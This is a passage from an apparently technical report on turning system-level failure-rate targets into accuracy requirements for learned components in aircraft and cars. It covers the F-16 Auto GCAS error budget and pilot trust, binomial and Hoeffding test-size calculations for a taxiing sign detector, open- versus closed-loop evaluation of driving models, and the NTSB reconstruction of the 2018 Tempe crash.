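If engineers add another 50 metres of buffer, some recoveries will start 2 seconds early and pilots will object. The "do not impede" requirement therefore limits how much safety the project can gain by adding margin. Further gains require a better map, better navigation or a more accurate model of the aircraft. Adding up the worst-case errors is cautious, and engineers may be able to justify a smaller total if they can show that the errors are independent.

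The effect of a terrain error also depends on the dive angle. In a 10-degree dive at the same speed, the aircraft descends only about 35 metres per second, or about 52 metres in 1.5 seconds. The same 20-metre terrain error now uses almost 0.6 seconds, while a 0.2-second delay uses no more time than before. Shallow dives therefore determine how accurate the map must be. They also show the weakness of earlier research, which measured nuisance by height above the ground, because a 150-metre buffer gives 1.5 seconds in the steep dive but more than 4 seconds in the shallow one.

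### What each part has to deliver

Auto GCAS locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map, projects its recovery path and compares that path with the terrain nearby. If the path is about to meet the terrain, the system triggers the recovery. The first version, begun in 1984, used a radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground below. Versions with a terrain map followed between 1990 and 1992.

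The requirement to avoid collisions determines how accurate the terrain map, navigation and trajectory prediction must be. Navigation has to be accurate horizontally as well as vertically. Where the ground rises one metre for every two metres of horizontal distance, a horizontal error of 30 metres makes the expected ground height wrong by 15 metres, which would exceed the budget in the example.

The "do not impede" requirement determines the trigger timing and the recovery manoeuvre. At 3 g, the pull-up in the example would lose about 273 metres instead of 137, so it would have to start almost 1.4 seconds sooner. That alone would use nearly the whole allowance for a pilot who knows the aircraft can pull 5 g. This is a problem for civil aircraft, whose certified autopilots generally command less than 2 g. Early flight tests reported by LeClair and colleagues suggest that gentler manoeuvres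 can work if the aircraft has several escape paths to choose from.

"Do no harm" leads to self-checks and the pilot's override. For example, in the FAA VAIL project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a tutorial for an open-source version, the system disables itself if it cannot verify which way up the aircraft is, because pulling up while inverted would take the aircraft towards the ground. This reduces protection, which is acceptable under the ranking. The override lets the pilot stop a mistaken recovery, but only if the pilot is alert and has time to recognise the mistake.

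LeClair and colleagues propose numerical limits for all three requirements in small civil aircraft. In cruise, an erroneous activation that creates a risk of collision should occur at most once in 100,000 flight hours. Nuisance activations and failures to clear the terrain should each occur at most once in 1,000 hours. The limit is strictest for "do no harm", which also comes first in the ranking, but it is the same for the other two requirements.

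LeClair and colleagues also use a risk ratio, which divides the collision risk with the system by the risk without it. A ratio below one means that the system reduces the total risk. If a system prevents 50 of 100 expected collisions but causes 10 new ones, its ratio is 0.6, even though ten aircraft that would have been safe without it hit the ground. They therefore want a stricter limit on collisions that the system causes than on those it fails to prevent.

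Flight testing alone cannot verify such a limit. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an event occurs less than once in 100,000 hours, testers would need about 300,000 flight hours without one. The test campaign by LeClair and colleagues lasted 61.3 hours. They therefore call for Monte Carlo simulation, which simulates a very large number of flights under randomly varied conditions.

### Pilots' trust before and after deployment

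Before the system entered service, Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about it. The pilots' trust depended most on the system not intervening needlessly. They also trusted it because its recovery maneuver, a wings-level, 5 g pull-up, was the one they had learned to fly themselves, and because two chevrons on the head-up display move together as a recovery approaches, so the pilot can see it coming.

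Niedober and colleagues asked engineers on the programme to plot their trust in the system against its capability. On average, their points moved towards the line where trust matches capability but ended slightly on the side of too little trust. Since each engineer supplied both values, the graph shows only whether they believed their trust was calibrated.

*Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises a 2015 to 2018 field study of about 500 operational F-16 pilots. The activation rate in the table appears to be the share of pilots who had experienced an automatic recovery.

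| Year of study | Surveyed | Interviewed | Trust | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, moderate at best | About 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | About 34% |

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, early errors caused uncertainty, and some units flew with it switched off. In the second year, a video of the system rescuing a student became what Lyons calls the tipping point. Instructors also familiarised pilots with the manoeuvre by having them practise with a related function that triggers an automated recovery by hand. By the third year, the system was part of pilot training.

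Several things changed at once, so the study cannot show how much each contributed to the rise in trust. The number of respondents also fell by almost half, and if sceptical pilots were less likely to answer, the rise is overstated. Higher trust was not necessarily better calibrated, since the moderate trust of the first year may have been about right for a system that was still making errors. The share of flights with the system switched off would measure reliance more directly, but Lyons does not report it.

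The study also found growing concern in the second year about a new source of nuisance, and a fix was on its way in the third. So the 1.5-second limit, or the system built to meet it, did not prevent everything operational pilots would object to.

By the third year, units were also using the chevrons for strafing, in which pilots fire at ground targets. Lyons presents this as a sign of acceptance, but Lyons and colleagues had earlier warned that pilots might use the chevrons to fly closer to the ground and take more risk. The design assumes that pilots fly as they did before they had Auto GCAS. If that assumption is wrong, the system could meet every component requirement and still save fewer lives than expected.

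### Aircraft saved, and the limits of the record

AFRL credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, a count that its undated page still gave in December 2025. That is about one aircraft a year. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* projects 34 aircraft saved over 15 years, or more than two a year, though that figure includes aircraft saved from mid-air collisions. Counting a save requires judging that the pilot would not have recovered in time, which is easy for the unconscious student but harder for a pilot who was only distracted.

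AFRL also claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain. Lyons and colleagues describe 98 per cent as a design figure based on historical accidents, so it is not a success rate measured in service. The FAA VAIL project claims that the F-16 had no such accidents in more than eight years after installation, but it cites no accident records. Even 11 rescues without a failure would be weak evidence for 98 per cent, because a system that worked only 90 per cent of the time would have a 31 per cent chance of achieving the same record.

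Some gaps in protection arise because an aircraft lacks Auto GCAS. A 2001 crash killed a test pilot and a photographer in an F-16 without the system, according to Air Force Reserve Command. The first version in service also excluded older F-16s with analogue flight controls. Other gaps come from the requirements. LeClair and colleagues give the example of a design that disables the system when the landing gear is down, which keeps it from interrupting landings but also from preventing a collision on the approach. And because Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's path with a stored map, it cannot avoid a mast that is missing from the map.

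Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that a 2010 test project carried out more than 2,000 automatic recoveries. Engineers have since changed the trajectory predictions, altitude buffers and pilot interface to widen protection and reduce nuisance.

### What does not carry over to learned components

The error budget works because Auto GCAS has one narrow task. The ground does not move and is mapped before take-off, and an explicit physical model predicts the pull-up. LeClair and colleagues describe such a system as deterministic and bound by clear rules that engineers can test one by one, but they still consider it difficult to find every unsafe behaviour.

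It also helps that the F-16 needs only one manoeuvre, the wings-level pull-up, since fighters have enough thrust to climb away steeply. For slower aircraft, the FAA VAIL project uses at least three manoeuvres: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. The software must predict all of them and choose one. Hobbs and colleagues add that safety guarantees become invalid if the real aircraft differs significantly from its model, and that predictions tend to become less accurate as the recovery gets longer.

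The time budget cannot cover a learned detector's missed detections. If the detector places a glider 20 metres from its true position, engineers can convert the error into time, as they do with the terrain map. But if it misses the glider altogether, there is no error in metres to convert and no buffer is large enough, so misses need a separate limit. Engineers also cannot reuse the 1.5-second figure, because pilots gave it for approaching the ground, and another aircraft may turn.

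Auto GCAS can still protect an aircraft whose planner is a learned component. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this type of safeguard does not depend on how the main controller works, so it can correct a neural network as readily as a human pilot. But the safeguard's inputs must be trustworthy. Auto GCAS avoids the ground using a map and a navigation system whose errors engineers can measure in advance, while a safeguard against hitting the glider may rely on the same learned detector that failed to warn the planner.

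## Turning a failure-rate target into an accuracy requirement

Engineers decide how often a detector may miss a glider altogether by starting from a failure rate that the aircraft must not exceed. Aviation already sets such rates. The hard part is converting a limit on failures per flight into a required number of correct answers per hundred images, a target that a team training a detector can work towards.

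### Putting the requirement into words

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, give example requirements for a pedestrian detector in a car approaching a crossing. They first require the detector to identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position when the car is 50 metres away, without specifying a metric. They then express "identify" in terms of the bounding box, the rectangle that a detector draws around an object in an image. No box may be more than 10 per cent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. Their more detailed examples include a position within 5 pixels of the true one and an accuracy of at least 0.93 in identifying whether anyone is present. The detector must also perform as required in all the lighting it will meet, whatever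 the person's pose.

Hawkins and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a component to do and what its explicit requirements state. The gap grows when a component takes over a judgement from a person, because nobody had to define "pedestrian" for a human driver. In their own example, a detector that never draws a box would satisfy the limit on box size without detecting anyone. If people appear in only 5 per cent of images and testers measure accuracy over all of them, the same detector would be right 95 per cent of the time, which could satisfy the accuracy requirement too.

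The guidance warns against relying on a single measure for reasons like this. It also recommends checking the requirements by expert review or by simulating a system that meets them, which would quickly expose the detector that draws no boxes. But the figure of 0.93 is only an example, and Hawkins and colleagues do not derive it from an acceptable accident rate.

That omission is common. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) surveys the literature and finds few concrete methods for tracing a learned component's requirements to those of the system. Neither AMLAS nor SACE, its companion guidance for whole autonomous systems, explains in detail how to do it. The paper also cites work showing that high recall does not translate directly into safe operation.

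There is less evidence about what developers do in practice. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey covering 58 autonomous components, such as vision-based navigation. Developers specified 53 per cent of them the same way as ordinary components, and used natural language more than twice as often as formal notation. However, the answers date from April to June 2019, and only 12 per cent of the components used machine learning. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how teams specify learned detectors now.

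### A traced chain for a lane-keeping car

In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) put numbers on the whole chain. Their car keeps to the centre of a motorway lane at 31 metres per second, using a learned detector that finds the lane markings. The chain runs as follows:

- **Car:** it leaves its safe area with a probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour, or 1 in 100 million.
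- **Perception:** its estimate of the car's sideways position is wrong by more than 0.66 metres for at most 143 consecutive images, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.
- **Detector:** its accuracy is at least 0.889, its recall is above 0.910, and its precision, the share of reported markings that are real, is above 0.995.

The detector's figures depend heavily on how errors in successive images affect one another. In the calculation, the probability of errors persisting through 143 images must stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. If errors were independent, even a detector that was wrong in 86 per cent of images, far too many for use in a car, would meet this limit, because 0.86 to the power of 143 is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

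Shahbeigi and colleagues therefore assume that errors tend to persist, and represent this with a growth factor of 1.05. This gives a maximum error rate of 2.7 per cent, or an accuracy of 0.973. Multiplying 143 error probabilities together, each 5 per cent larger than the one before, reproduces their result. But on that reading the probability of error exceeds 100 per cent after about 75 images, so the model cannot be literally true. The result is also very sensitive to the growth factor, for which they give no data. A factor of 1.06 would roughly halve the maximum error rate, to 1.4 per cent.

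The paper then relaxes the accuracy requirement from 0.973 to 0.889, which allows about four times as many errors. It cites protection elsewhere in the design and offline validation results but shows no calculation for the change. It also replaces a limit of 0.66 metres on the largest sideways error with a limit of 0.66 metres on the average squared error. Average squared error is measured in square metres, and limiting it does not rule out a single large error.

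An engineer can trace each figure in the case study upward to the judgement behind it. But the accuracy figure of 0.889 does not follow from the hourly limit, so an engineer who changed that limit could not recalculate the accuracy.

### A budget for missed signs

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, gives a derivation that readers can recalculate. It uses a system from an earlier case study by Dmitriev and colleagues that alerts an aircraft's crew when they approach a restricted area while taxiing. A neural network detects no-entry signs in images from a forward-facing camera. The system can also brake the aircraft by itself, but the derivation covers only the alert.

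Safety engineers first rate how serious a failure would be. The case study rates a faulty alert as "minor" because the pilots are still looking for signs themselves. US guidance for small aeroplanes allows a minor failure once in 1,000 flight hours.

The engineers then divide the permitted rate using a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and branches down to its possible causes. If any one of several causes can produce the event alone, their small probabilities roughly add up, so the total must stay within the permitted rate. If two independent causes must occur together, their probabilities multiply. In this tree, hardware faults, a malfunction of the cockpit warning system or a failure to confirm a sign can each prevent a correct alert.

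The case study allows a sign to go unconfirmed on 4 in 10,000 flights. An average flight passes two signs, so the study halves this figure, and the learned component may fail to confirm a sign in 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The halved figure is a limit for each sign, so "operation" below means one approach to one sign.

Putting a learned component in a fault tree departs from normal practice. DO-178C, a central standard for airborne software, deliberately avoids failure probabilities and instead requires a more rigorous development process where failure would be more serious. A trained network always gives the same answer for the same image, but Pai explains that it can still have a failure probability because the images the aircraft meets vary randomly. If the network gets 1 per cent of them wrong, its failure probability is 1 per cent, and this figure changes with the mix of images. *Machine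 Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) from the aviation, rail and car industries, lists probabilistic assessment first among seven challenges for certification.

The budget also depends on the rest of the design. If a second detector checked for the same signs and independently missed 1 per cent of them, the first could miss 2 per cent instead of 0.02 per cent. But fog can hide a sign from two cameras at once, and then the two miss rates can't simply be multiplied.

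Fog can also hide the sign from the pilots, although the "minor" rating assumes that they would normally see it. Pilots who rely on the alert may also look outside less. Hawkins and colleagues tell engineers to consider this kind of automation bias when they allocate requirements. If overtrust makes a missed sign more serious than "minor", the whole budget allows too many failures.

### From one sign to one image

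The component examines 12 images and confirms a sign if it detects one in at least six of them, so it does not have to find the sign in every image. The number of images it can examine depends partly on the pilot's reaction time. At 30 knots, the aircraft travels 46 metres during the assumed reaction time of 3 seconds and another 20 metres while braking. If detection starts 85 metres from the sign, that leaves 19 metres for examining images, which the aircraft covers in 1.2 seconds. To examine 12 images in that time, the component must examine about ten per second.

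Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. The component fails if it misses the sign in seven or more of the 12 images. If the misses are independent, the binomial formula gives the probability of failure:

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i images are misses. The result reaches the budget of 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, which lowers the component's failure rate to about 0.5 in 10,000. A miss rate of 0.1 means a recall of 90 per cent, so a detector team could receive the same requirement that seemed uninformative about gliders.

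The number of detections needed for confirmation also matters. The table uses the same formula and adds a hypothetical detector that reports a nonexistent sign in 10 per cent of images.

| Detections needed out of 12 | Highest miss rate per image that meets the budget | False confirmations per 10,000 sets of images |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | About 17% | 43 |
| 6 | About 12% | 5 |
| 7 | About 8% | 0.5 |

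Lowering the threshold allows the use of a worse detector but produces more false alerts, which could lead pilots to ignore the system. Pai leaves false detections for later work and acknowledges that this makes the current requirements too optimistic.

A slower pilot also leaves less time for detection. With a reaction time of 3.5 seconds, the detector has only about 0.7 seconds, enough for seven images. If it needs four detections out of seven, a miss rate of 0.1 produces 27 failures in 10,000, almost 14 times the budget. The detector's accuracy requirement therefore depends on the assumed pilot reaction time, and the detector team needs to know if that assumption changes.

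A requirement can also be too weak because of where it places the probability. Suppose it reads "with a probability of at least 0.9998, if a sign is present, the component confirms it". If only 1 taxi operation in 10,000 passes a sign, a component that never confirms anything meets this requirement. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem and extends a NASA tool that turns structured English into logical formulas. The extended tool places the probability after the condition, as in "whenever a sign is present, the component shall, with a probability of at least 0.9998, confirm it", so the probability applies only to operations that pass a sign.

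### How many images to test

Testers cannot know the network's true miss rate over every image it will ever meet, so they estimate it from a sample. Pai allows the estimate to be wrong by half the margin between 0.1 and 0.124, which is 0.012. The probability of a larger error must be at most 1 in 1,000. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of images, then gives the sample size, where ε is the permitted error and δ is the probability of exceeding it:

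n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) = ln(2,000) / (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,400

Halving ε would quadruple the number of images. Pai notes that less conservative methods need fewer images; a normal approximation, for example, would need about 6,800 for a miss rate near 10 per cent.

The images must be independent and represent the conditions in which the aircraft will operate. Successive images of the same sign are almost identical, so the safest way to get 26,400 independent images is to take one from each of 26,400 approaches.

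The labels must also be accurate. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and were on average only 81 per cent consistent. No-entry signs are surely easier to label than web pages, but the margin between the target and the limit is only 2.4 percentage points, and inconsistent labels for faded or half-hidden signs could use up much of it.

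### When the misses come together

The binomial formula assumes that missing the sign in one image does not make a miss in the next more likely. This is implausible for a camera moving towards a sign. If the network misses the sign because the paint has faded, it will probably miss it again a tenth of a second later for the same reason.

Suppose the network always misses 1 per cent of signs and misses the others in 9.1 per cent of images, independently. Its average miss rate is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.091, or 10 per cent, so it meets the requirement. Yet at least 1 per cent of operations fail, which is 50 times the budget. A network that otherwise performed exactly as specified would exceed the budget if it always missed more than about 1.5 signs in 10,000.

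Less extreme variation in the miss rate can also exceed the budget. Suppose that low sun raises the miss rate to 40 per cent in 5 per cent of approaches, and that the rate is 8.4 per cent in the rest. The average is again 10 per cent. In low sun, the component misses the sign in seven or more images on 16 per cent of approaches, so about 0.8 per cent of all operations fail, which is 40 times the budget.

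A test on 26,400 images from separate approaches would correctly measure a miss rate of about 10 per cent but would not reveal either problem, because one image per approach cannot show whether misses occur on the same approach. Testers need all 12 images from each approach. With these, even 300 approaches to different signs would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that the first network always misses.

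### Pai's defence of the assumption

Pai concedes that successive images are not independent, but replies that the formula only sets the requirements. To verify them, testers must use realistic sequences of images and check all ten requirements in the paper, including the original limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000 operations. A network that always misses 1 per cent of signs would breach that limit even though its average over single images is acceptable.

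This defence holds as long as the project tests that limit. But Pai also claims that the image requirements meet the safety budget "by construction", which does not follow, because the construction assumes independence. The two examples above meet the 10 per cent limit but exceed the budget many times over. Pai argues correctly that random misses lie between the best and the worst consistent behaviour, so a requirement derived from random misses does not protect against the worst case.

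A component can also meet its budget without meeting the limit on single images. A network that missed every second image would always detect the sign in six out of 12, so the component would always confirm it, despite a miss rate of 50 per cent. Real networks are unlikely to miss images so regularly, but the example shows that the average miss rate does not determine whether the component meets its budget. The average also counts every miss equally, a problem that hazard-specific error metrics are meant to address.

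Another of Pai's requirements is closer to what is needed. It limits the share of misses in a set of 12 images to 0.187, which allows at most two misses. But if this applies to every set, a network with independent misses at the specified rate of 0.1 would breach it on 11 per cent of approaches. If it applies to the average, it is looser than the 10 per cent limit and would not rule out clusters of misses.

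The 10 per cent figure is still a useful development target when a team wants to compare networks quickly. The contract with the detector team should also limit failures per approach and require separate results for conditions such as low sun and faded paint. Shahbeigi and colleagues argue that developers must eliminate failures that specific inputs reliably trigger, rather than accept them on the basis of a probability. In their view, any reproducible failure found in validation invalidates the earlier assumptions, so the team has to repeat the safety process.

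### Testing whole approaches

Testing the original limit directly avoids the assumption about successive images. By the same calculation as for missed takeovers, testers need about 15,000 independent operations without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 2 in 10,000. If they see one failure, they need about 23,700 operations in total.

So the direct test needs fewer approaches than the 26,400 independent images of the more cautious method, but more than the 6,800 of the less cautious one. It is also the only one of these tests that measures the quantity the fault tree limits. But 15,000 approaches to the same 50 signs at one airport are not independent, because a faded sign is faded on every approach. The approaches have to cover different signs, airports, weather and times of day in realistic proportions.

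A component with the specified miss rate of 0.1 may still fail the test. If its misses are independent, it averages about 0.5 failures per 10,000 operations, a quarter of the permitted rate, but it has only a 47 per cent chance of completing 15,000 operations without a failure. Improving that chance of passing requires a better component or a longer test that allows some failures. If the team retrains the network after a failure, it can't simply combine the old and new results, because the retrained network may fail on different signs.

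The calculation above is for a minor failure. To show that the lane-keeping car meets its limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, testers would need about 300 million hours without a failure. No project can do that before release, so for serious failures engineers have to combine smaller tests with a model of how the parts fail together. That model again relies on the independence assumption.

### What aviation rules require

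Pai expects regulators to require a link between a learned component's accuracy and the permitted failure rate. EASA's March 2024 concept paper proposes such a link, but Pai finds it does not explain how to derive valid requirements or choose their values.

Binding European rules are still in preparation. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the European Union's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) gave its planned date as 2026. EASA also released a new version of its concept paper in June 2026, which it still described as a "proposed" issue in September.

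Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the AI Act applies to civil aviation mainly through the sector's own legislation, so manufacturers will have to look to EASA's rules, not the Act, for the details.

An industry committee run jointly by two standards bodies, SAE International (G-34) and EUROCAE (WG-114), is writing a more specific standard for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025. Slides from September 2025 on SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target publication date, but it is unclear whether the committee met it. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists a supporting document with a target date of June 2027. Pai's work has informed the committee, but the final standard may not adopt the method.

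Certification projects are going ahead in the meantime. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said an AI-based system for detecting other aircraft might be certified early in 2026. EASA would support it with continuous safety assessment in service. Over time, this assessment could supply the thousands of independent encounters that a manufacturer cannot collect before approval. It could also reveal misses that occur together, if the aircraft records whole encounters and someone can later establish which traffic was actually there.

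## How a component can pass its tests and the system still fail

A supplier's detector can meet its recall figure, and the aircraft can still fly too close to gliders. This can happen because the detector's misses cluster together, or because the test measures a property that the aircraft does not need. Most component tests are open-loop, meaning engineers run the component on recorded data and compare its output with the right answer. In a closed-loop test, the output moves a real or simulated vehicle, which changes what the component receives next.

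### Four ways to measure the wrong property

An average score counts every error equally, however dangerous it is. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) point out in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* that the usual detection score penalises missing a distant parked car as much as missing a car that brakes hard just ahead. The direction of an error also matters. A car brakes early if its detector places a truck two metres too near, and late if it places the truck two metres too far away. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* that standard measures of overlap and position can give the same score to a dangerous bounding box and a safer one.

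Scoring each frame separately ignores the order of the errors. Suppose an aircraft flies at 70 metres per second and its guidance is wrong by one degree in every frame. If the error is always to the left and nothing corrects it, the aircraft is about 37 metres off its line after 30 seconds. If the error changes sides every tenth of a second, the aircraft stays within about 12 centimetres of the line. The average size of the error is one degree in both cases.

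Some of the output that a test scores never reaches the planner. The driving system that Schreier, Renz and colleagues built for *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) passes an object to the planner only after tracking it for four consecutive frames. A detector that repeatedly found a car in three frames and missed it in the fourth would have a recall of 75 per cent, but if each miss restarted the count, the planner would never receive the car.

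A better component can make the system worse if engineers tuned later parts to the old component's errors. Suppose a detector reports every distance 10 per cent too short. The aircraft turns away from traffic too early, so the planner team lowers the minimum reported distance from 500 metres to 450, which corresponds to a true distance of 500. Then the detector team corrects the error. The new detector scores better on every test, but the aircraft now passes traffic at 450 metres instead of the intended 500.

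### Planners that predict well and drive badly

Driving researchers have compared open-loop scores with closed-loop results for years, mostly in simulators. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 neural networks to steer a simulated car from camera images. They measured each network's steering error on recorded drives, then had it drive to destinations in an unfamiliar town. Among the better half of the networks, the correlation between average squared steering error and the share of completed trips had a magnitude of only 0.39, on a scale from 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (a perfect linear relationship).

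Two of the networks had similar average steering errors, but one completed most of its trips while the other crashed in every trial, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. Such a mistake lasts only a second or two, so it barely changes the average over hours of driving.

Improving the test data raised the correlation more than improving the formula did. The best alternative formula raised it to 0.65, while adding views from two cameras angled to the sides raised it to 0.77. Recordings of a competent driver contain few moments when the car is off its line, and the side views resemble the images a network would receive at such moments. Surprisingly, adding up the errors over successive frames did not improve the correlation, even though a steady bias is more dangerous than random noise.

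*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) reports planners with conflicting open-loop and closed-loop scores in nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of real driving. The open-loop score measures how closely an eight-second plan matches what the human driver did, and the closed-loop score covers collisions, progress and comfort. Both run from 0 to 100.

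| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, with traffic that reacts |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rules for following traffic | 38 | 77 |
| Learned prediction of the human's path | 86 | 54 |
| Improved rules | 42 | 92 |
| Improved rules with a learned correction | 84 | 92 |
| Exact replay of the human's path | 100 | 80 |

The learned correction doubles the open-loop score of the improved rules but doesn't change how the simulated car drives, because the car's controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan and the correction alters only what comes after them. A supplier paid by open-loop score could therefore claim a large improvement without making the car drive any better.

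The nuPlan benchmark paper, *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), warns that the simulated traffic follows rules similar to those of the simple planner, which may favour that planner. This cannot explain the whole gap, because the simple planner still scores 76 and the learned prediction 50 when the other vehicles replay their recorded movements instead.

Researchers have since tried to design open-loop scores that predict driving better. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar tested 82 versions of one driving network on 36 simulated routes. The two formulas that had done best in 2018 had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with the Driving Score, a common closed-loop measure that multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and other violations. Their own formula reached 0.69 by giving more weight to errors made when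 the network was uncertain. They optimised some of its weights, so part of the gain may come from fitting. A correlation of 0.69 accounts for only about half of the variation in the Driving Score.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, report a more encouraging result for a newer kind of open-loop score. It checks whether a plan would hit anything, leave the road or make too little progress, rather than how closely it matches the human's path. Across eight planners with published results on both kinds of test, rankings by this score and by Driving Score had a correlation of 0.90. For the older measure, distance from the human's path, they report a correlation of −0.36 across seven planners, although the figures in their table give about −0.14. With only seven planners, neither of these last two values is distinguishable from zero.

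The newer score's collision component had a correlation of only 0.45. SafeDrive, the planner with the best collision mark, ranked third in the open-loop test and fifth in the closed-loop one. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for driving too slowly. But they also say that the closed-loop scoring they used reports slow driving separately, and two planners that made less progress than SafeDrive in the open-loop test beat it in the closed-loop one. The cause of the drop is therefore unclear. Chance may contribute, since a single planner's Driving Score varies by about five points between runs.

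They also suggest that the effects of small tendencies grow over a route. A planner that drives slightly too slowly loses about 2 per cent of its progress score in a four-second test, but over a whole route it may miss a green light and have to wait through the red. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

Closed-loop scores also have faults. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) repeats a warning that the Driving Score can fall when a car drives further. Suppose a car hits another vehicle once in each third of a route, and each collision multiplies its score by 0.6. It scores 24 if it stops two-thirds of the way and 21.6 if it finishes. To find out whether a component makes collisions rarer, a project should count collisions. A 2026 survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, treats open-loop scores as proxy evidence and recommends pairing at least one of them with a closed-loop test in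 which the traffic reacts.

### Detectors judged by the driving they produce

The evidence for ordinary component scores is stronger for detectors. Schreier and colleagues tested each of 16 detectors in the same simulated car and changed nothing else. Average precision, the standard detection score, had a correlation of 0.81 with the Driving Score and 0.90 with the number of collisions. Choosing among these detectors by average precision would have worked fairly well.

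Two features of the experiment probably strengthened the correlation between detection scores and collisions. First, all 16 detectors fed the same planner, as the researchers caution. Second, they calculated the detection scores from recordings of the same drives on which they counted the collisions, so the test data contained exactly the situations that the car had got into. A supplier's test set rarely contains those situations. The 2018 steering study also suggests that this matters, since its correlation rose when the test data included views from off the ideal line.

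In an earlier study that Liao and colleagues summarise, average precision had a correlation of 0.70 with the simulated collision rate, while their own safety-oriented measure reached 0.93. Their measure gives lower scores to boxes that place an object too far away or leave part of it uncovered. Other researchers have yet to confirm the 0.93 figure, but it suggests that average precision falls short partly because it doesn't account for some errors being more dangerous than others.

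An alternative is to score a detector by its effect on a planner. Philion and colleagues give a planner the true objects and then the detector's objects, and measure how much the predicted path changes. They showed online workers pairs of faulty detections that this measure and a standard score ranked differently, and asked which was more dangerous. In 730 responses covering 75 scenes, the workers agreed with the planner-based measure 79 per cent of the time. However, the responses were opinions about danger rather than measurements of it, and some workers' comments showed that they had misunderstood the task. Schreier and colleagues tested how well two simpler planner-based measures correlated with collisions in simulation. The correlations were 0.77 and 0.65, both lower than for average precision.

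Planner-based scores also depend on the planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which proposes such a score, says that scores are comparable only if they come from the same planner. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) connected detectors to two planners and simulated 16-second drives from many starting points. When the planners received the true objects in the cameras' view instead of the detectors' output, one completed 89.7 per cent of the drives without a collision, rule violation or other failure. The other completed 56.8 per cent, so better detection alone could not be expected to prevent most of its failures. After three detectors were adapted to the vehicle, the first planner did better with all three, but the second did better with only two.

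### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
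|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

When the car first detected the pedestrian, it was about 110 metres away and travelling at 44 miles per hour. With firm braking it could have stopped in about 28 metres. But whenever the software changed its classification of an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. A person walking for five seconds covers about 7 metres, or two lanes, so her earlier positions would have shown that she was crossing. Without them, the software repeatedly treated her as a new object that was standing still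 or moving along the road. By the time it placed her in the car's path, only about 23 metres remained.

The detector would have scored well throughout those 5.6 seconds on a test of whether it had found something at her position. A classification test would have recorded some wrong labels, but these alone need not be dangerous, because a car should avoid a bicycle as well as a pedestrian. The danger came from what the next component did each time the label changed, and only a test that included both components and a moving person could have shown it.

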